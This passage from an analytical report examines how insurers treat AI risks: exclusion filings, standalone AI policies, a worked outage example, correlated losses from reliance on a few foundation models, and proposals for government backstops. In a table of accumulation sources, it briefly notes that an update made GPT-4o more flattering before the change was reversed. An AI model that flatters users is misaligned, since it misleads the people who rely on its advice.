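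Berkley's exclusion, reprinted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies to a company's failure to notice content that somebody else made with AI. It also applies to promises made by a customer-service chatbot, which is almost exactly what happened in the Air Canada case. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD wrote a nearly identical definition to help governments regulate AI, where breadth is useful, but in an insurance exclusion that definition would include even a spam filter.

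Leung and colleagues date Berkley's filing to late 2025, but National Law Review had already printed the whole endorsement around the middle of that year. Both dates can be right if Berkley introduced the form first and filed it with some state regulators later.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

American insurers generally have to file new forms with state regulators before using them, so new exclusions are fairly easy to track. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, summarises filing data that the firm Insuraviews collected from January to late April 2026. Seven insurers filed over 60% of the generative AI exclusions. About 40% of all the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main liability policy has reached its limit.

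Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of the AI filings and rejected less than 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, gives an approval rate of over 80% for requests from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures may be compatible. More than half of the filings Insuraviews counted had been neither approved nor rejected, presumably because they were still pending, and regulators had approved about 98% of those they had decided. When regulators rejected a filing, it was often because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI properly.

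But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use a form, and many filed forms go unused. In June 2026, Insurance Insider's sources did not often see the AI exclusions in American policies. Liability insurers were competing hard for customers at the time, and a policy with less cover is harder to sell. London had no equivalent forms. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, made the highest forecast, that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

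Few claims have tested any of this. In October John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In a survey by another broker, Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This seems to point the other way, but a loss need not lead to a claim, and the survey result doesn't show what share of customers had losses. As of July, no leading court decision had interpreted an AI exclusion. Insurers have clearly prepared to exclude AI losses, but it is still mostly a forecast that they will fight over them as they fought over pandemic losses.

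### The AI cover on sale

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. The oldest product in Leung and colleagues' survey is Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, which backs a performance guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. Armilla, an agency that sells policies on behalf of insurers, launched AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million and ties the cover to an audit of the customer's AI agents. The Information reported that standalone policies had limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. The largest of these limits is less than 4% of what Merck said it lost to NotPetya.

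Leung and colleagues also tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats, such as false outputs and deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance products or exclusions, then used public material to code each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
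| None found, or not applicable | 969 | – |

The figure of more than half comes from counting what insurers say in public, and it includes no data on claims paid. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", the researchers coded hallucination as covered without seeing the contract, and they call the result an upper bound. Fourteen of the 26 products are AI policies or endorsements, so affirmative answers were bound to be common, and a start-up's policy with a handful of customers counts as much as all standard cyber insurance. The researchers also coded ISO's forms as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion, but they warn that ISO's wording, read literally, would exclude many more. The table shows which AI risks at least one insurer offers to cover, but not what share of businesses' AI losses is insured.

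### A retailer whose AI supplier fails

Suppose an online retailer takes $100,000 a day in orders and cannot process them without a supplier's AI model. The model goes down for seven days. The retailer loses $700,000 in sales but saves $420,000 on goods and delivery, so its insurable loss is $280,000.

The retailer would probably get nothing from an ordinary property policy. Palanda (2026), in *Six Tips for Evaluating and Mitigating AI-Related Business Interruption Risk*, expects claims for AI breakdowns to fail the physical-loss requirement, as most pandemic claims did. Even the North Carolina ruling might not help, because the restaurants in that case had lost the use of their dining rooms, while the retailer can still enter its warehouse. The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, is more hopeful that property insurance might pay when, for example, a logistics platform fails. That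 seems plausible mainly when the failure has a physical cause, such as a fire at the supplier's data centre, and the retailer's policy covers damage at suppliers' premises.

A cyber policy is more likely to pay, because it can cover lost income without physical damage. The retailer would need a clause that covers failures at suppliers, not just failures of its own systems. Some of these clauses require an attack, so a botched software update would not count. Suppose the clause covers any outage, with a 12-hour waiting period and a $150,000 limit for supplier failures. The insurer would owe $260,000 for six and a half days, but the limit cuts that to $150,000, leaving $130,000 of the full week's loss uncovered. If the model had kept running all week but quoted the wrong prices, there would have been no outage, and the retailer might have recovered nothing under this clause.

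The ISO exclusions would not affect the claim, which is for the retailer's own lost sales. They change liability policies, which pay when somebody else makes a claim against the retailer. Berkley's exclusion is also limited to claims against the policyholder. It would matter if shareholders sued the directors for relying on a single AI supplier. An AI exclusion in the cyber policy itself would be much worse for the retailer, and Regulation Tomorrow reports that insurers have begun to add AI exclusions and lower AI limits to cyber policies. A retailer that checks only whether its general liability policy has the new ISO form would miss these changes.

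### How far "arising out of" reaches

ISO's and Berkley's exclusions use the phrase "arising out of", which American courts often read as requiring only a loose causal link. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several contributing factors.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire run of defective goods. If the goods injure people, the manufacturer could say that the injuries arose out of the defect, which existed before the AI inspected the goods. The insurer could answer that nobody would have been hurt if the AI had worked, which is the same "but for" reasoning that British insurers used about local COVID-19 cases. The two sides could also dispute whether the system is generative, because it creates no pictures or text, but "pass"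 is arguably a response.

Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* sets out several arguments that policyholders' lawyers can make against a broad reading of these exclusions. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and some have refused to apply them where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. An American liability insurer must also usually defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. If a patient sued a clinic over both bad chatbot advice and an ordinary nursing error, the insurer would therefore probably still have to defend the clinic. The most ambitious argument is that an exclusion cannot eliminate the cover that the customer paid for. This has some force for an AI company whose E&O policy contains Berkley's exclusion. It is much weaker for a shop whose policy contains CG 40 47, because that policy still pays when a customer slips on a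 wet floor.

Policyholder Pulse also argues that the new exclusions are evidence that older policies cover AI. Knutsen and Stempel made the same argument about viruses. Trade commentary on the ISO forms gives the argument some support. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) says the forms clarify that general liability insurance was never written with generative AI in mind, but also that attaching them will generally reduce coverage. Policyholders may hardly need this argument, though, because older liability policies cover bodily injury unless something in them excludes the claim, and a person injured because of a chatbot's advice has plainly suffered a bodily injury.

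### Whether the exclusions are a good idea

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. An underwriter who cannot exclude AI from a policy might refuse the customer. Separate AI cover should also prevent a bakery that barely uses AI from subsidising a company that relies heavily on it. This is a good argument as long as buyers can get separate cover at a price and limit that suit them. A small firm that does not know it has lost the cover will not look for a replacement, and a large one may want a limit far above $50 million.

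The claim that exclusions make policies clearer is less convincing. Doyle warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and his colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is a new version of an old risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" it from the other causes of a loss. Both work for a broker, whose clients want more cover, but the vision system example supports their argument. An exclusion is clear if buyers can tell in advance which losses it removes, and few could do so if its definition of AI includes spam filters.

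Lloyd's 2019 bulletin let insurers clarify their policies by either granting or excluding cover, whereas ISO's three forms only exclude it. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, told Insurance Insider that he saw "a growing appetite" for wording that spells out AI cover. Such wording would address the complaint about clarity better than a broad exclusion does, but insurers would then have to price the risk.

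## Whether private insurers can carry correlated AI losses

An insurer that covers AI by name has to estimate how often a customer's chatbot or hiring tool will go wrong. It also has to allow for thousands of customers having a loss in the same week because they all use the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build their own products. The argument that private insurers cannot carry such shared losses has four steps:

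1. Many businesses depend on a few foundation models.
2. One fault can therefore harm many policyholders at once.
3. The total could exceed insurers' capital.
4. So, without public support, private insurers will limit their cover or fail to pay.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford one very large AI loss, but not an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

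Few people who make this argument compare AI with a pandemic. The clearest comparison is in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It groups failures of foundation models with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, but concedes that insurers prefer the comparison with cyber insurance. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, mention COVID-19 mainly to show how large a catastrophe can be, and take their main lesson from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leung and colleagues think pandemics are easier to insure than AI failures.

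### How many businesses rely on the same models

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the underlying computing, storage and networking. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so gains if businesses think AI is risky but insurable. His 36 co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and several insurers, though they don't all endorse every claim.

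The 80% is a market share, so it doesn't measure how much a business would lose without its model. A firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails would barely notice an outage, while an online retailer that couldn't process orders during one would lose almost all its sales. The 80% may also be less reliable than it looks, because Trout and colleagues later list the share of AI agents relying on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

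They also write that most application developers keep "hot backups", meaning another provider's model that can take over immediately. If that is right, one provider's outage would stop far fewer businesses than its market share suggests. But they cite no evidence for it, and a backup may be much worse at the job. CSIS reports that large companies accept liability terms from AI providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without frontier AI. This is good evidence that companies depend on the leading providers as a group, but weaker evidence that they depend on any one of them.

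### How one fault could spread

Trout and colleagues describe six sources of accumulation risk, and only some of them involve a model breaking down.

| Source | How it could produce many claims | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the law | One ruling makes many AI users liable | Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance near collapse in the 1980s |
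| Cloud companies | A regional outage disables many AI agents | Cyber insurers have modelled such outages for years |
| Popular applications and tools | A bug reaches every customer of one developer | Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from all Salesforce Agentforce agents |
| Foundation model providers | A faulty update or a withdrawal affects everything built on the model | OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025, then reversed the change a week later |
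| Weaknesses common to all models | One attack works against every provider | Researchers have demonstrated attacks, but none has caused a major loss |
| Interactions between agents | Agents set off feedback loops, as trading programs have done in flash crashes | Experiments and small real cases, with no catastrophic loss |

A very large loss is less likely because each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Developers also patch and rebuild their systems every few months, so a hidden defect has less time to produce claims than a toxic chemical that injures people for decades.

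However, frequent updates also deliver new faults to every customer at once. A backup helps only if somebody knows when to switch to it. An outage is obvious, but slightly worse medical or financial advice is not. The GPT-4o update introduced a fault of this less obvious kind, and most backups would not have protected customers from it.

According to Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, the insurer AXA XL named an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four AI loss scenarios, but it did not specify which policy would cover the loss. The provider would probably pay little. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. Most of the loss would therefore fall on customers and their insurers.

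### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A US government order caused a shared interruption in June 2026. Anthropic received the export control order on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

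The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included reporting malicious activity, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days of suspension worldwide. Customers who reached the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud also lost access, so using a different cloud company did not protect them.

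No insurer appears to have reported a claim from the episode, most likely because few businesses could have built anything essential on the models before the order came. The models were only three days old at the time (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Many businesses could also go back to an older model. The research firm Gartner advised companies to separate work that another model could take over from work that people would have to take back.

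Cover would have been doubtful anyway, because civil authority clauses require property damage nearby, and a cyber policy's clause on supplier failures may not apply when a government orders the supplier to stop. Gartner warned that most companies' contracts with AI vendors did not provide for such an order.

The episode shows that a single decision can take a model away from all its customers at once, but it is a poor guide to what that would cost customers who had relied on the model for a year. The interruption also seems closer to a lockdown than a technical fault would be, since officials caused it, decided how long it lasted and damaged no property. Schanz and colleagues raised the same problem about pandemics.

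### How large the losses could be

Trout and colleagues put the limit of private insurance at roughly $50 billion. They expect insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes smaller than that and almost none for larger, "societal-scale" ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They compare three past events:

- The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world, cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars.
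- The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost it about $150 billion in 2026 dollars.
- COVID-19 cost it about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars.

These are losses to the American economy, and insurers would owe only a fraction of them. For the 2001 attacks, Trout and colleagues attribute $42 billion to destroyed property and $14 billion to loss of life. Most of the rest came from economic activity that stopped because people were afraid, a loss few policies cover. COVID-19 cost more than 130 times as much as the 2001 attacks, yet both simply count as above the $50 billion threshold.

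That line makes sense as a guess at how much insurers would stake on a risk they do not know how to model. It cannot be the point at which they run out of money, because it is about 6% of the $800 billion surplus that American property and casualty insurers reported in 2020, and insurers have paid claims of about that size after a single hurricane.

The amount insurers would owe depends on policy limits. Suppose 10,000 businesses had the online retailer's policy, which pays at most $150,000 for a supplier's failure. An outage that hit all of them would cost insurers no more than $1.5 billion. Losses would reach $50 billion only with about 333,000 claims at that limit. Silent cover is riskier for insurers because it has no separate limit for AI losses, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it makes up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The AI exclusions introduced since 2025 therefore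 lower the risk that insurers will run out of money, but businesses are more likely to have to bear the losses themselves.

Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the amount differed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity, and that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The warning is weak evidence because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable disaster in a prospectus. The settlement suggests that one AI company can incur losses larger than the cover it can buy. But $1.5 billion is about 0.2% of insurers' surplus, and the settlement does not show whether losses at thousands of companies would exhaust the rest.

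### Whether a model failure is harder to insure than a pandemic

Leung and colleagues tested foundation model concentration against six criteria that they condensed from Berliner's checklist.

| Criterion | Their verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are random | Met | Customers do not choose when a model fails |
| Insurers can estimate likelihood and size | Partly met | Providers publish outage records, but serious failures are rare |
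| Losses are independent | Failed | Every business using the model has a loss together |
| The maximum loss has a limit | Failed | The number of businesses exposed is large and growing |
| Buyers can afford the premium | Failed | A price that reflected the worst case would be too high |
| Policyholders do not cause the loss | Met | Customers do not control the provider |

All three failures come from correlation between losses, as several of the pandemic failures did. The finding on maximum loss is also too strict, because an insurer can cap its own loss by limiting its policies, whatever happens to the economy.

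Leung and colleagues judge false outputs, or hallucinations, to be insurable on all six criteria, including independence. Yet one of their examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain kinds of question. A hallucination caused by one customer's careless set-up is an independent loss, but one caused by the model is correlated with other customers' losses. An insurer that covers hallucinations therefore also takes on some of the concentration risk.

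Leung and colleagues claim that hurricanes and pandemics suit conventional reinsurance because an outside event triggers the loss, and the loss grows with something measurable, such as infections. They think foundation models lack both features. The claim about pandemics is wrong for business interruption. Most businesses lost income because governments closed them or customers stayed away, and the length of a closure did not depend on infections alone. Schanz and colleagues found no workable price for broad pandemic cover. Leung and colleagues' table of remedies also cites pandemic pools as a precedent for special arrangements, which insurers would hardly need if ordinary reinsurance were enough.

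The claim is also partly wrong about AI. The June order was an external trigger with a recorded time. AI losses are also easier to diversify than pandemic losses in one respect, because one provider's failure need not affect its competitors' customers. If the three leading providers split 80% of the market equally, a failure at one would affect about 27% of deployments, even if none had a backup. An insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on each provider, whereas it could not have found customers unaffected by COVID-19. This limit helps only with faults confined to one provider and would not protect the insurer from an attack that succeeds against every model.

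Leung and colleagues make a stronger argument about severity. Nobody has a scale for model failures comparable to wind speed for storms, and insurers have almost no past losses from which to build one.

### What each remedy fixes

Insurers are already limiting their cover. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, though not all of the groups use them. These filings are poor evidence that insurers are limiting cover because AI losses are correlated, since an insurer that merely lacked data would file the same exclusion.

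The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to grow as it did for cyber risks. That is plausible for ordinary losses but less convincing for a failure that hits thousands of policyholders, because the AI policies on sale have low limits and often exclude large failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues hope for cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 but expect the largest catastrophes to need other sources of money.

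| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits and exclusions | Caps what one event can cost an insurer | Businesses bear the rest |
| Mutual insurer owned by AI developers | Gives members a reason to inspect one another and pay for safety research | Too few members to spread losses well |
| Pool of businesses that use AI | Pays routine losses and buys outside cover for large ones | Members may all use the same model |
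| Catastrophe bonds | Add investors' money to insurers' capital | They are expensive, and the trigger may not match the losses |
| Government backstop | Pays when private capital is not enough | It can weaken the incentive to prevent losses |

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear plants. The mutual's main benefit would be supervision of its members, because pooling reduces risk little when there are few of them. Even if three equal members had independent losses, pooling would cut the standard deviation of the average loss only to 58% of what each would face alone, compared with 1% for 10,000 members. The members would also share a reputation, so an accident at one could hurt them all just when the mutual needed their money.

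Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined event occurs. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues. Defining the event is difficult for AI losses. Leung and colleagues suggest that a bond could pay out when a provider has an outage, a model is suspended, or claims reach a set level. A bond tied to suspension could have paid out in June 2026, when insurers seem to have had no losses. A bond tied to outages would pay nothing if a model kept running but gave bad advice.

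### Government backstops

Backstops exist for terrorism and nuclear accidents. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose lenders required the cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. In return, the Treasury pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, within an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme.

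The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided liability for nuclear accidents into layers. Private insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million for an accident and the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop.

CSIS writes that private insurers became willing to cover nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risks only after governments agreed to take the largest losses. That is broadly true of nuclear and terrorism risks, but Congress never agreed to do this for pandemics. Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act in May 2020 to cover future outbreaks. Once insured losses passed $250 million, the Treasury would have paid 95% of what participating insurers owed above their deductibles, with a limit of $750 billion a year.

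The bill died in committee. Insurers' trade groups, including APCIA, had proposed instead that businesses buy protection directly from the federal government. Some insurers evidently did not want to sell pandemic cover even if the government paid 95% of the cost above a deductible. The pandemic therefore supports the claim that insurers may need public support, but it also suggests that they may not get it.

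CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for AI, modelled on Price-Anderson, and adopt it in stages. The first stage would be a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can set the layers sensibly without loss data. CSIS also proposes a working group of state and federal regulators to review the AI exclusions, and licensed organisations to verify companies' AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification scheme, paid for the CSIS paper, and one of its staff co-wrote Trout's report, so the two reports are not fully independent.

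Nuclear power is an imperfect model, as CSIS admits. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known addresses under one regulator, whereas businesses have connected foundation models to millions of processes. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them, to avoid another dispute like Merck's over the war exclusion. The law should also specify whether a government order counts, because if it does, taxpayers would insure businesses against decisions like the one in June.

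### Whether a backstop would make losses more likely

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard. If the government pays for the worst losses, insurers have less reason to check how their customers use AI, and AI companies have less reason to prevent a disaster. Trout and colleagues, who support a backstop, cite evidence that the terrorism programme has had this effect. They call the programme a straight subsidy because insurers pay nothing in advance for the protection. The government can, however, recover some of its money through later surcharges.

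One proposal is to make the AI industry pay for losses first, before a government guarantee applies. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every nuclear reactor owner can owe money after an accident at another owner's plant, so they all have a reason to care about one another's safety. The government has earned modest net revenue from the arrangement. In an AI version, the government could also charge premiums and require security measures in exchange for its guarantee.

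They add that governments are already exposed, because after a large enough disaster a government will probably rescue important companies whether or not it promised to. Without a formal promise, it collects no premiums and sets no conditions beforehand. This is the best reply to the objection, but it holds only if Congress imposes the premiums and conditions, and the terrorism programme shows that it may not.

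CSIS is less convincing when it argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and it never pays out, because a guarantee can change behaviour long before anyone claims on it. A developer that expects the government to cover the worst outcome may spend less on preventing it, and a smaller safety budget might be the only sign of this for years.
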